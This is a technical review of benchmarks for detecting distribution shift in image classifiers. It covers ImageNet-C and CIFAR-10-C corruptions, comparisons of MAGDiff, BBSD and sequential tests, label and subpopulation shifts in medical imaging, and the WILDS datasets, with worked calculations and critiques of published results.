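ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C starts from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Both datasets contain 75 corrupted copies of each image, one for each combination of 15 corruption types and five severities. The types belong to four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

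Three of them show how differently the corruptions act on pixels. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. The Gaussian noise is of the same kind as in *Failing Loudly*, with the result clipped to the valid range:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma z), \qquad z \sim N(0,1).$$

The brightness corruption raises every pixel's brightness by the same constant b, again with clipping. The contrast corruption pulls each pixel towards the image's average value m,

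$$x' = m + c\,(x - m),$$

with c between 0 and 1. At c = 0.1, a pixel that was 0.5 brighter than the average is only 0.05 brighter afterwards, and the image looks almost uniformly grey.

### What a severity level fixes

A severity level fixes the parameters of one corruption, such as σ, b or c, for one collection of images. Two laboratories that test on "Gaussian noise, severity 3" from ImageNet-C therefore test on the same shift. But the construction does not make severity 3 noise equivalent to severity 3 fog.

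Corruptions of equal severity can differ in their statistical distance from the clean images. Even when two corruptions change each pixel by the same amount, one can be much easier for a given detector to find. For example, in greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels, noise with σ = 0.2 and a brightness change of b = 0.2 both typically change a pixel by 0.2, ignoring clipping. The noise mostly cancels over the 1,024 pixels, so it moves the image's average brightness by only about 0.006, while the brightness change moves it by the full 0.2. But the noise adds 0.08 to the variance of the difference between neighbouring pixels, and the brightness change adds nothing. A detector that relies on average brightness would therefore rank these two shifts in the opposite order from one that relies on fine texture.

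Corruptions of equal severity can reduce accuracy by different amounts, because the loss depends on the classifier. A network trained on noisy images may lose little accuracy from noise that ruins another network's predictions. Severity also does not measure how often such images occur in practice.

### Activation graphs against classifier outputs

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) uses its own graded corruptions, which are of the same kind as those in the two suites, and reports detection rates separately by corruption and level. It compares BBSD, which tests the classifier's output probabilities, with a method that tests the network's internal activity.

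Their method looks at one layer of the classifier. If h_i(x) is the signal that enters the layer at unit i, and W_ji is the weight of the connection from there to unit j, the activation graph G(x) is the table of products W_ji h_i(x). For each class c, the method averages this table over training images of the class and measures how far a new image's table is from that average. Since the weights are the same for every image, the squared distance simplifies to

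$$\mathrm{MAGDiff}_c(x)^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j W_{ji}^2\Big)\big(h_i(x) - \bar h_{c,i}\big)^2,$$

where h̄ is the average signal for the class. MAGDiff is thus a weighted distance from the typical internal signal of each class. With ten classes it yields ten numbers per image, and from there the procedure is the same as for BBSD: one KS test per number, with the Bonferroni correction. Any difference in detection rate must come from the representation.

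The experiments use Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and a combination of rotation, translation, zoom and shear, each at six levels. Arnal and colleagues repeat every test on 1,500 random windows, so sampling error is at most about 2.5 percentage points. The table gives detection rates on MNIST for windows of 100 images, half of them corrupted.

| Corruption | Detector | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
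|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | BBSD | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 72% | 99% |
| Noise | MAGDiff | 7% | 29% | 62% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Blur | BBSD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Blur | MAGDiff | 4% | 4% | 28% | 63% | 85% | 92% |
| Geometric change | BBSD | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 12% | 37% | 86% |
| Geometric change | MAGDiff | 10% | 33% | 54% | 79% | 91% | 99% |

BBSD almost never detects the blur in windows of this size, probably because blur, like faint noise, barely changes the classifier's outputs. A blurred 7 may produce noticeably weaker internal signals than a sharp one, but the classifier still assigns both a probability close to 1 for the class "7". Blur also reduced the MNIST classifier's accuracy very little, so the shifts that BBSD misses here are nearly harmless.

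The table probably overstates the gap between the methods. BBSD's detection rate for faint blur is near zero, so its actual false-alarm rate on MNIST must be far below the nominal 5%. Saturated outputs could also cause this low rate, because they produce many tied values, which make the KS test conservative. Setting both detectors to the same actual false-alarm rate would raise BBSD's detection rates by an unknown amount.

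Results on larger images suggest that most of the advantage is real. The detection rates below are for windows of 1,000 images at level II, with half of the images corrupted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and all of them corrupted on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Corruption, level II | MNIST: BBSD / MAGDiff | CIFAR-10: BBSD / MAGDiff | Imagenette: BBSD / MAGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 100% |
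| Blur | 0.1% / 41% | 59% / 100% | 18% / 100% |
| Geometric change | 28% / 100% | 32% / 93% | 10% / 83% |

On Imagenette, BBSD's detection rates in the smallest windows are between 2% and 5%, so there is little sign of an overly strict threshold, and yet it misses most shifts. Even at level VI, with 1,000 images and all of them corrupted, it detects noise in 34% of windows, blur in 47% and the geometric change in 16%. (The published table lists identical MAGDiff rates for noise at levels IV and VI on Imagenette, for all seven window sizes, which looks like a copying error.)

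Arnal and colleagues chose the corruption levels separately for each dataset and type of corruption, so that both methods would barely detect the weakest level and easily detect the strongest. Level II noise therefore differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the jump in BBSD's detection rate from 6% on MNIST to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that noise is easier to detect in photographs. Choosing levels this way helps reveal differences between two detectors, but the average detection rate depends partly on how many difficult levels the experimenters included.

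With 1,000 images, MAGDiff detects 80% of shifts and BBSD 59%, averaged over datasets, corruptions, levels and affected fractions. Arnal and colleagues caution that the precise averages mean little. BBSD's 59% combines settings where it always raises an alarm with settings such as faint blur on MNIST, where it raises an alarm in about one window in a thousand. The average also hides the effect of the chosen layer. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, MAGDiff scores 45% with the last layer and 54% with the third layer from the end, while BBSD scores 46%.

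### A generative model of fine detail

BBSD and MAGDiff both depend on a classifier, which may have learned to ignore the detail that a corruption alters. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) train a generative model on clean images instead of using a classifier. They test it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet200-C, a 200-class version of the suite. They score single images, as outlier detectors do, so their results are not comparable with detection rates for windows of images.

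CovariateFlow, a model by Viviers and colleagues, splits an image x into a blurred version x_L and the remaining detail, x_H = x − x_L. It then learns the probability density p(x_H | x_L), which describes the detail that normally accompanies a given blurred image. The network is a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that allows an exact calculation of this density. Because every step is reversible, the network keeps fine noise that a compressing network would discard. They warn that resizing images before a test can change the fine detail enough to obscure a shift.

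A detector that flags only low probability densities can catch noise but miss blur and low contrast. Noise lowers an image's density by adding detail that is improbable under the model. Blur and low contrast remove detail, and flows often assign a higher density to the resulting smooth images than to the ones they were trained on. Viviers and colleagues therefore combine the density with the size of its gradient with respect to the image, and flag images whose combined score is far from the normal range in either direction.

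Brightness is a difficult case for this design. Adding a constant to an image before blurring gives the same result as adding it afterwards, so the whole change goes into x_L and x_H stays the same, apart from clipping. The model can detect the change only if it has learned that brighter regions normally contain different detail. It could plausibly learn this from camera noise, which varies with brightness, but the signal is indirect. Viviers and colleagues report accurate detection on both suites overall, but an overall figure for 15 corruptions could be high even if the model failed on one or two of them.

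### Streams of corrupted images

The most detailed results on ImageNet-C come from *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026). Its detectors process images one at a time rather than waiting for a full window, and raise an alarm when the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold designed to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm near 5%. The paper measures performance by delay, the number of corrupted images before the alarm.

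For each image, the detector computes only the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is zero when the classifier is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. The classifier is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In each run, the detector receives a reference set of clean images, then a stream of up to 8,000 more clean images, and then images with one corruption at severity 5. It must raise an alarm within the first 2,000 corrupted images. Each setting has 150 runs, one for each combination of 15 corruptions and ten random orderings.

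Liu, Prinster and Orabona compare three tests. The standard test adds each new image to its reference set. The conditional test keeps the reference set fixed so that corrupted images cannot contaminate it. Their own test also keeps the set fixed, but it restarts at every image so that a long run of clean images doesn't slow its reaction. The table gives median delays after 8,000 clean images.

| Test | Reference images | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Runs missed |
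|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 100 | 119 | 84 | 47 | 1,064.5 | 8% |
| Conditional | 100 | 398.5 | 318.5 | 215.5 | 1,364 | 9% |
| Standard | 100 | 265.5 | 240.5 | 191 | 383.5 | 0% |
| Restarting | 1,000 | 54.5 | 45 | 31 | 130.5 | 0% |
| Conditional | 1,000 | 250 | 220.5 | 165 | 425.5 | 0% |
| Standard | 1,000 | 270 | 241 | 192.5 | 390.5 | 0% |

Every test takes longest to detect digital corruptions, although all four families are at severity 5. Much of this difficulty comes from the entropy score. Liu, Prinster and Orabona also calculate the delay of an idealised test that is given the start of the shift and uses the fixed weighting of the evidence that works best in hindsight. With 1,000 reference images, this test still needs 19 images to detect digital corruptions, compared with 6 to 8.5 for the other families.

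With few reference images, the two tests that keep the reference set fixed often miss the brightness corruption. These tests subtract a safety margin because a small reference sample estimates the normal entropies imprecisely. Evidence accumulates only if the average percentile of the new entropies among the reference entropies differs from 50 by more than the margin. The margin is about 14 percentage points with 100 reference images, 9 with 250 and 4 with 1,000. Severity 5 brightness moves the average percentile by less than 14 points, so with 100 reference images, testing more new images would not help. With 500 or more reference images, both tests detect every corruption in every run. The standard test has no margin and detects brightness once its reference set has grown.

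The pooled figures obscure this failure. When the corruption begins immediately and there are 100 reference images, the restarting and conditional tests each detect 93% of shifts. A test that occasionally missed any of the corruptions could have this rate, but so would one that always detected fourteen corruptions and never detected brightness, since 14 out of 15 is also 93%. Medians by family obscure the failure too, because a single undetected corruption accounts for too few of a family's runs to determine the median.

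Which test looks best depends on whether one compares median or mean delays. With 100 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the shift, the median delay over all corruptions is 114.5 images for the restarting test and 250.5 for the standard one. The mean is at least 398 for the restarting test, counting each miss as 2,001 images, and 297 for the standard one. An operator who mainly expects noise, blur or bad weather would prefer the restarting test, but one who must not miss a compression fault or a brightness change would prefer it only if more reference images were available.

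Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, run a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C, also monitoring entropy but with much smaller reference sets. Their main comparison covers all 15 corruptions at severity 5, with the shift starting at the first image. They count the images each test needs to detect the shift in 80% of 150 trials. With 20, 30 and 50 reference images, their own test needs 28, 23 and 20 images, and the standard test needs 176, 61 and 40. The conditional test needs 3,757 images with 30 reference images and 94 with 50. With 20, it never reaches 80% in a stream of 5,000 images. The safety margin again explains much of this, because the formula that gives 14 points for 100 reference images gives about 30 points for 20 images. Kuang and Xia avoid the margin by calculating exactly how the ranks of new images behave when no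 shift has occurred.

An 80% criterion leaves even more room for hidden failures, because a test can meet it while missing three of the 15 corruptions in every trial. A corruption that made the classifier more certain about some images and less certain about others would be especially easy to miss. The standard and conditional tests, and the basic version of Kuang and Xia's, detect overall increases or decreases in entropy, so the two effects could cancel. In simulations with such symmetric changes, all three had detection rates near zero after 1,000 observations, while a version that measures distance from the middle of the reference values detected nearly all of the changes.

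## Removing classes and changing the mix of subgroups

Label shift and subpopulation shift change only the proportions of images already found in the source, whereas noise and blur produce images that do not occur there. For example, when a hospital opens a clinic in a retirement town, a larger share of its X-rays will be of old people. Benchmark designers imitate these shifts by removing part of a class, or by sampling some groups of patients more often than others, without altering any image.

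### Mixtures of the same groups

Suppose the source consists of groups g, such as classes, hospitals or age bands. Let P_g be the distribution of images within group g, π_g the group's share of the source, and ρ_g its share of the target. Then

$$P=\sum_g \pi_g P_g, \qquad Q=\sum_g \rho_g P_g.$$

If the groups are the classes, this is label shift. If they are hospitals or age bands, it is subpopulation shift. Let r be the largest of the ratios ρ_g/π_g. For any set A of images,

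$$Q(A)=\sum_g \rho_g P_g(A)\;\le\; r\sum_g \pi_g P_g(A)=r\,P(A).$$

An image that cannot occur in the source therefore cannot occur in the target either. The inequality also applies to the set A of images that an outlier detector flags, so any detector that flags 5% of source images flags at most 5r% of target images. Removing one of ten equal classes raises the share of each of the other nine from 10% to 11.1%, so r is 1.11 and the detector flags at most 5.6% of target images.

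The limit is looser when a group that is small in the source makes up most of the target. If one class out of ten makes up the whole window, r is 10, and the detector could flag up to half of the images. It would reach half only if nearly all the source images it flags belonged to that class, which is unlikely unless the class looks unusual.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used MNIST to test ODIN, an outlier detector that flags images on which a classifier has low confidence. They set its threshold to flag 5% of source images and used a target that contained only 5s. When the source contained no 5s, ODIN flagged 80% of the target. When the source contained all ten digits, ODIN flagged 4% of the target, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.44.

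Yet this shift is easy to find by counting. Three random digits are all the same about 1% of the time, so a window that begins with three 5s is good evidence of the shift. Counting ODIN's flags over a window would also test the window, but weakly, because it takes about 3,500 images to tell a rate of 4% from 5%.

### How many images it takes to notice a missing class

The following figures are a worked example, not a published result. Take ten classes that each make up 10% of the source, and remove a fraction δ of class 0. Its share of the target is then

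$$\rho_0=\frac{0.1\,(1-\delta)}{1-0.1\,\delta},$$

which is 9.1% for δ = 0.1, 5.3% for δ = 0.5 and 0% for δ = 1. The other classes each rise slightly. For a chi-squared test on the class counts, the size of the shift is

$$w^2=\sum_{c}\frac{(\rho_c-0.1)^2}{0.1}=\left(\frac{0.3\,\delta}{1-0.1\,\delta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the classifier predicts every class correctly and the operator knows the source proportions exactly. With nine degrees of freedom and α = 0.05, the test has 80% power when n·w² is about 15.65. The window must therefore contain about 17,000 images for δ = 0.1, 630 for δ = 0.5 and 140 for δ = 1. This standard formula slightly overestimates the window sizes for the two larger shifts, because the counts vary less once class 0 is rarer. Correcting for this gives about 560 and 106 images.

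The chi-squared test checks for any change in the ten class shares, so an operator who knew in advance to watch class 0 would need about half as many images. For complete removal, a simpler rule works better, which is to raise an alarm if any of the ten classes is missing from a window of 51 images. This rule always detects the complete removal of class 0, and it raises a false alarm in at most 4.6% of windows when there is no shift. But it would detect the removal of half the class in only about 9% of windows.

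Classifier errors raise all these numbers because they shrink the changes in the predicted shares. If the classifier is right with probability a for every class and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, each change is multiplied by (10a − 1)/9, and the required window grows by the inverse square of that factor.

| Classifier accuracy | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17,000 | 630 | 140 |
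| 90% | 22,000 | 790 | 180 |
| 70% | 38,000 | 1,400 | 320 |
| 50% | 86,000 | 3,200 | 710 |

Real classifiers make uneven errors across classes, which can make a shift harder to detect than evenly spread errors would. If a classifier cannot tell 0s from 6s, replacing 0s with 6s does not change the distribution of its predictions, however accurate it is on the other digits. In the MNIST experiments of Lipton and colleagues, power rose with the quality of the classifier, and a test on its predictions was nearly as powerful as a test on the true labels. The test on true labels is a natural comparison because, under label shift, an image provides no evidence of the shift beyond its class.

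The operator usually has to estimate the source proportions too. With 10,000 source images and 10,000 target images, as in *Failing Loudly*, even a chi-squared test on the true labels would detect the removal of a tenth of class 0 in only about a quarter of trials.

A similar calculation accounts for BBSD's knock-out results in that benchmark. The output for class 0 is close to 1 for images of class 0 and close to 0 for the rest, so the KS gap between source and target is roughly the change in the class's share, which is 0.009, 0.047 or 0.10 for the three removals. With ten outputs and 10,000 source images, the test can detect a gap only if it is at least about 0.17 in a window of 100 images, 0.057 in a window of 1,000 and 0.024 in a window of 10,000. It should find none of the removals at 100 images, mainly the complete one at 1,000, and the complete and half removals at 10,000. The detection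 rates would then be near 0%, 33% and 67%, compared with published rates of 7%, 40% and 70%.

### Three tests on subgroup shifts

Koch and colleagues (2023) applied the domain-classifier test, deep-kernel MMD and BBSD with KS tests to subpopulation shifts. In their main experiments, the source is a mixture of subgroups and the target contains only one of them.

They first created an artificial subgroup by covering part of the digit with a rectangle in half of the MNIST source images and all of the target images. A digit classifier trained on the source images was right on 98.6% of intact digits and 91.9% of covered ones, so the shift lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 91.9%. The domain classifier and the deep kernel both detected the shift reliably with 100 images, though the domain classifier performed much better. BBSD's power stayed low even with 500 images, probably because most covered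 digits still received confident predictions.

The second dataset was the WILDS version of Camelyon17, which contains patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Hospitals prepare and stain tissue differently, and a tumour classifier's accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% across them. When the target came from a single hospital, the domain classifier detected the shift very reliably, and the deep kernel did well with about 50 or more patches. BBSD was weaker, and its performance varied widely between hospitals.

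All the patches come from only 50 slides, and the unshifted control windows all came from the same test slides. The measured false-alarm rate of about 5% therefore doesn't account for ordinary differences between slides, and new slides from the same mix of hospitals might set off more alarms. Whether a shift to one hospital is harmful also depends on the classifier. In 2022, Koch and colleagues studied hospital 3 because their tumour classifier did worse there. In the 2023 study, another classifier scored 92.5% on hospital 3, well above its average, though this is the same hospital only if both papers number the hospitals the same way.

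The third dataset contained about 130,000 retinal photographs from EyePACS, which provides screening for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). The deployed model grades the disease from 0 to 4 and was right on 86.8% of test images. The table gives detection rates by window size, with the domain classifier first and the deep kernel second. Each rate is based on 100 windows, so its standard error is at most five percentage points.

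| Target contains only | Share of source | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with another eye disease | 10% | 68% / 12% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 40% | 16% / 9% | 86% / 14% | 100% / 22% | 100% / 94% |
| Women | 60% | 7% / 5% | 58% / 4% | 78% / 6% | 100% / 18% |
| One ethnic group (average) | varies | 79% / 20% | 93% / 65% | 99% / 80% | 100% / 90% |

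BBSD did well only on the first shift, probably because cataract or glaucoma affects the predicted grade. It detected the quality shift in 24% of 100-image windows and failed to detect the sex shift.

The order of difficulty partly follows from the mixture formula. If the target consists only of a group with source share π, then

$$Q-P=(1-\pi)\,(P_1-P_{\text{rest}}),$$

where P_1 is the distribution of that group and P_rest that of everyone else. The squared MMD is (1 − π)² times what it would be between the group and the rest. This factor is 0.81 for patients with another eye disease, 0.36 for adequate quality and 0.16 for women. Even if the groups differed equally in appearance, the shift to women would need about five times as many images as the shift to patients with another eye disease. In fact it is harder still, since experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. It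 is also harmless by accuracy, which is 87.9% for women and 86.8% overall.

Koch and colleagues also varied the strength of the quality shift by oversampling adequate images. They found that the domain classifier was reliable even at a factor of five, which they describe as small. If the factor is a sampling weight, it raises the share of adequate images from 40% to about 77%, and few hospitals would see a change that large. A change from 40% to 50% is a sixth of the difference between source and target in the table, so by the squared rule a kernel test would need about 36 times as many images to detect it.

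### Why the domain classifier won, and what it needs

The domain classifier's lead contradicts earlier results by Liu and colleagues, who found it weaker than their deep kernel on simpler data. Koch and colleagues suspect that this is because researchers know how to train ordinary classifiers well, while the deep kernel needs more tuning. The comparison was also uneven, since on MNIST and Camelyon17 the domain classifier was a deep residual network and the kernel used a shallow one. Koch and colleagues also trained the kernel to maximise MMD alone, without dividing by the standard deviation as Liu and colleagues do, because this had not helped in their own earlier tests.

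They checked some of these explanations on the retinal images. For the kernel, they had to shrink the images from 512 to 96 pixels across. Shrinking them for the domain classifier too made little difference except for the sex shift, where its detection rate with 100 images fell from 78% to 8%. Giving the domain classifier a shallow network cut its detection rate for the quality shift with 100 images from 100% to 49%. This was still above the 22% for the kernel, which by then used a deep network, so architecture explains only part of the domain classifier's lead.

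The detection rates in the table do not reflect how much training data the domain classifier needed. It was applied to 100 images, but only after training on many thousands, including thousands from the target. A manufacturer in the first month of deployment does not have that many target images. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, addressed this by varying the number of training images as well as the window.

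With 1,000 training images, the domain classifier still detected the shift to patients with another eye disease in every window of 100, and the quality shift in 81%. It detected the shift to women in 8% of windows of 100 and 4% of windows of 500, which is no better than chance, and needed 30,000 training images to reach 79% in windows of 500. BBSD also detected the shift to patients with another eye disease in every window of 100, without any training on the target, although the domain classifier performed better overall.

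Ethnicity gives a clean example of the (1 − π)² rule. Latin American patients made up 70% of the source and Asian patients 5%. If both groups looked equally different from everyone else, the shift to Latin American patients would need about ten times as many images. The domain classifier detected shifts to White, African and Asian patients perfectly with 100 to 500 training images, but needed 2,000 to come close for Latin American patients, and the other two tests failed. The study suggests that a shift towards a rare group resembles an out-of-distribution shift. (Its results for the deep kernel are hard to reconcile, since one table gives an average of 100% over ethnic groups in windows of 500, which would be impossible if the average included the Latin American shift that the text says it missed.)

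The 2024 study also tests a shift to photographs too poor for an expert to grade, which are absent from the source. The domain classifier detected this shift with 100 training images and a window of about 50, while BBSD needed only a window of about 50. Detecting the shift to adequate images, which also lowers image quality but introduces no new kind of image, took 500 training images and a window of 500.

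Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the performance measure. For patients with another eye disease, the grader's accuracy falls from 87% to 84%, but its sensitivity to disease that warrants referral rises from 66% to 82%, so it misses a smaller share of the patients who need treatment.

### Telling prevalence from appearance

If a clinic's classifier suddenly marks more patients positive, the disease may have become more common, or a new scanner may have made healthy lungs look cloudy. Recalibrating the outputs can often correct for a change in how common the disease is, but it can make predictions worse after a scanner change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* uses reweighting to test whether a detector can distinguish the two causes. Its experiments change the proportions of diseases, sexes, scanners and collection sites in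 chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and repeat each test 200 times.

They compare BBSD with MMD on image features from several networks. BBSD was clearly better at detecting changes in prevalence. With 1,000 images, the feature-based tests detected fewer than half of these changes on average, presumably because signs of disease account for little of the variation between images. The feature-based tests were better at detecting changes in appearance. BBSD detected fewer than 5% of the changes in sex ratio on chest X-rays. In windows of 250 mammography exams, it detected about 25% of scanner changes, while every feature-based test except one with random weights detected at least 80%.

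The best features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Without any training on the target, they detected 85% of changes in the mix of sexes with 250 chest X-rays and all of them with 1,000. In retinal photographs, such changes had been almost undetectable without tens of thousands of training images, so the difficulty of detecting a sex shift depends on the kind of image.

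The identification method runs both tests and, if either raises an alarm, estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs. It then resamples the source to match that prevalence and repeats the comparison. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If the features still differ, appearance has changed, and the method reports a mixed shift if the outputs differed before resampling but match afterwards. Otherwise, it reports a change in appearance alone.

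With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, it identified 89% of changes in scanner or site. Accuracy on mixed shifts varied between datasets. For shifts in both sex and prevalence, it was 97% on one set of chest X-rays and 75% on another.

The weak step is the estimate of prevalence, which is valid only if images within each class have not changed. If a new scanner leads the classifier to mark more healthy patients positive, the estimated prevalence rises although the true prevalence has not. The resampled source then contains more disease, and its outputs may match the target's. The method would report a mixed shift, and the operator would recalibrate for a rise in prevalence that had not occurred. The high accuracy on scanner changes suggests that this error was uncommon in these datasets, but it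 would occur if a scanner's effect on the images resembled the disease.

The study's controls are also more careful than those in Camelyon17 experiments that sample single patches. Each mammography exam contains four images of one patient, so the study samples whole exams and keeps them intact when shuffling for the permutation test. Treating the four images as independent would have produced too many false alarms.

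### Which changes resemble a new patient population

Removing a class is the easiest of these shifts to reproduce, but removing it completely is unrealistic for a hospital, where a common disease rarely disappears from one month to the next. Partial removal is more realistic, since a change of season or a new referral policy could reduce a disease's share of images from 10% to 9.1%, but detecting a change that small requires 17,000 images.

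Reweighting a recorded attribute has the advantage that related characteristics change with it. If women in the source are older than men or have more advanced disease, a window of only women will reflect that. But if the clinic records sex, it hardly needs an image-based detector for this shift. When 60% of patients are women, six patients in a row are all women only 4.7% of the time, so the clinic could tell from its records within a day that it was seeing only women.

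The more useful case is therefore an attribute that the clinic does not record. Koch and colleagues argue that image quality and other eye diseases often go unrecorded. To build such a test, the benchmark designer must know the attribute and withhold it from the detector. The detector does the same calculation whether or not the clinic records the attribute, so detection rates for recorded attributes are still informative about unrecorded ones. The exception is an artificial subgroup such as the covered digits, because one simple mark separates the groups, while real subgroups overlap more.

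A real change in population usually involves several attributes at once. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, lists changes in diagnostic guidelines, devices, demographics and laboratory tests among the causes, and warns that stable totals can conceal changes within subgroups. Suppose that ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men each make up 25% of the source, and 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the target. Half of the patients are still ill and half are still women. A benchmark that reweights one attribute at a time never produces this shift.

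Of these methods, modestly reweighting several attributes together, using real images, thus most resembles a new patient population. The mixed shifts in *Automatic dataset shift identification* come closest to this, though they combine only two changes. The larger benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues covers subpopulation shifts in 12 real datasets, but it compares 20 training algorithms and doesn't test detectors.

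Even careful reweighting leaves the images within each group unchanged. The old patients in the retirement town may differ from the old patients in the source, because they have other illnesses or the new clinic positions them differently for the X-ray. If they do, the mixture formula no longer holds, and a detector may find the shift more easily than a reweighted benchmark suggests.

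## What natural-shift datasets such as WILDS contain

Reweighting existing images cannot reproduce the differences between hospitals' slide stains or between the forests where wildlife cameras operate. Studying such shifts requires data collected in both places. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten such datasets with help from specialists in each field. They designed the suite to test whether trained models generalise to new conditions, so anyone who uses it to test shift detectors has to work around some of their choices.

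### Ten datasets divided into domains

Every sample in WILDS has an input x, an outcome y and a domain d, which records where the sample came from, such as a hospital or a camera. The source and target mix these domains in different proportions, and some target domains may be absent from the source. When source and target share no domain, Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization, and the target can contain images that never occur in the source. When every target domain also occurs in the source, the problem is subpopulation shift. Four of the datasets are hybrids of the two. In FMoW, for example, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, but both cover the same regions of the world, and Koh and colleagues report accuracy for the region where it is lowest.

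| Dataset | Task | Domain | Type | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Species in a photo | Camera | New domains | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue patch | Hospital | New domains | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | New domains | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of a molecule | Structural family | New domains | 34.4 | 27.2 |
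| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in a photo | Place and session | New domains | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Demographic mention | Subpopulation | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite | Year and region | Hybrid | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite | Country, urban or rural | Hybrid | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Stars from a review | Reviewer | Hybrid | 71.9 | 53.8 |
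| Py150 | Next token of code | Repository | Hybrid | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The size of the drop is not comparable between rows because they use different measures (PovertyMap's is a correlation, and most of the others are forms of accuracy). The score without shift also means different things in different rows. On GlobalWheat, a model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from other continents. Part of that gap arises because wheat heads are harder to find in some regions, such as those where they grow closer together. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another model on a mixture of source and target images, which scored 63.3% on the target, compared with 49.6% for a model trained only on European images. By this measure, better training data could close only about half of the original gap.

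Koh and colleagues prefer the second comparison because they want to know how much a better training method could improve performance. The first is more relevant to someone monitoring a deployed model, who needs an alarm if accuracy falls from 77% to 51%, whether or not any model could have done better on the new fields.

### Hospitals, cameras and comments

The Camelyon17 version in WILDS, which Koch and colleagues used for their hospital experiments, contains about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. Staining is thought to be the main difference between the hospitals. The classifier scored 93.2% on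 held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

That last figure is an average over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The shift harms some of the ten classifiers far more than others, but a test on pixels would give the same result for all of them because the images are the same. Koh and colleagues also selected patches so that half of those from each hospital contain tumour. This removes any difference between hospitals in how common tumour tissue is, although a real move to a new hospital could well include such a difference.

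iWildCam contains 203,029 photos from 323 motion-activated cameras. The classifier chooses among 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and accounts for about a third of the photos. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. Lighting, vegetation, camera angle and the mix of animals all differ from one camera to the next. The score in the table is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then gives every species equal weight. It falls by 16 points on the new cameras, while ordinary accuracy only falls from 75.7% to 71.6%. The shift therefore looks severe to an ecologist who is searching for rare animals and mild to one who is counting common ones.

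CivilComments consists of about 450,000 comments on online articles, annotated for whether each is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Koh and colleagues divided the articles at random, so the official training and test sets have the same distribution, and a detector should find no shift unless a researcher selects a subgroup. Their classifier was right on 92.2% of all test comments but on only 56.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one identity.

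A target that contained only such a group would usually be unrealistic, because every comment in it would have the same correct answer. A researcher could instead select all comments that mention Black people, for example. These make up less than 4% of the training data, so by the (1 − π)² rule, the squared MMD between the training data and this target would be at least 92% of the squared MMD between these comments and all the others. But accuracy could drop by much less than the 36 points in the table, since the target would contain both toxic and non-toxic comments. A monitoring team could also find this shift by counting words, because the mention is in the text.

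### What the choice of datasets means for detectors

WILDS includes only datasets where the shift causes a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues examined several other natural shifts and left them out because they reduced performance little or not at all. One was in a driving dataset, where a model identifies which of nine kinds of object, such as cars and traffic lights, appear in a photo. When they trained the model on a roughly equal mix of daytime and other images and tested it on images not taken in daytime, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7%. When they trained on images from New York and tested on images from California, accuracy fell by one point. On Amazon reviews, a model trained on reviews up to 2013 did at most 1.1 points worse on later years than a model trained on those years.

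A detector might well flag the missing daylight. The alarm would be correct, because the distributions do differ, but the operator would have no reason to intervene. A benchmark built only from WILDS would contain no such case, so it could show how often a detector catches harmful shifts but not whether it can tell them from harmless ones. The datasets that Koh and colleagues rejected would therefore be useful additions to a detector benchmark.

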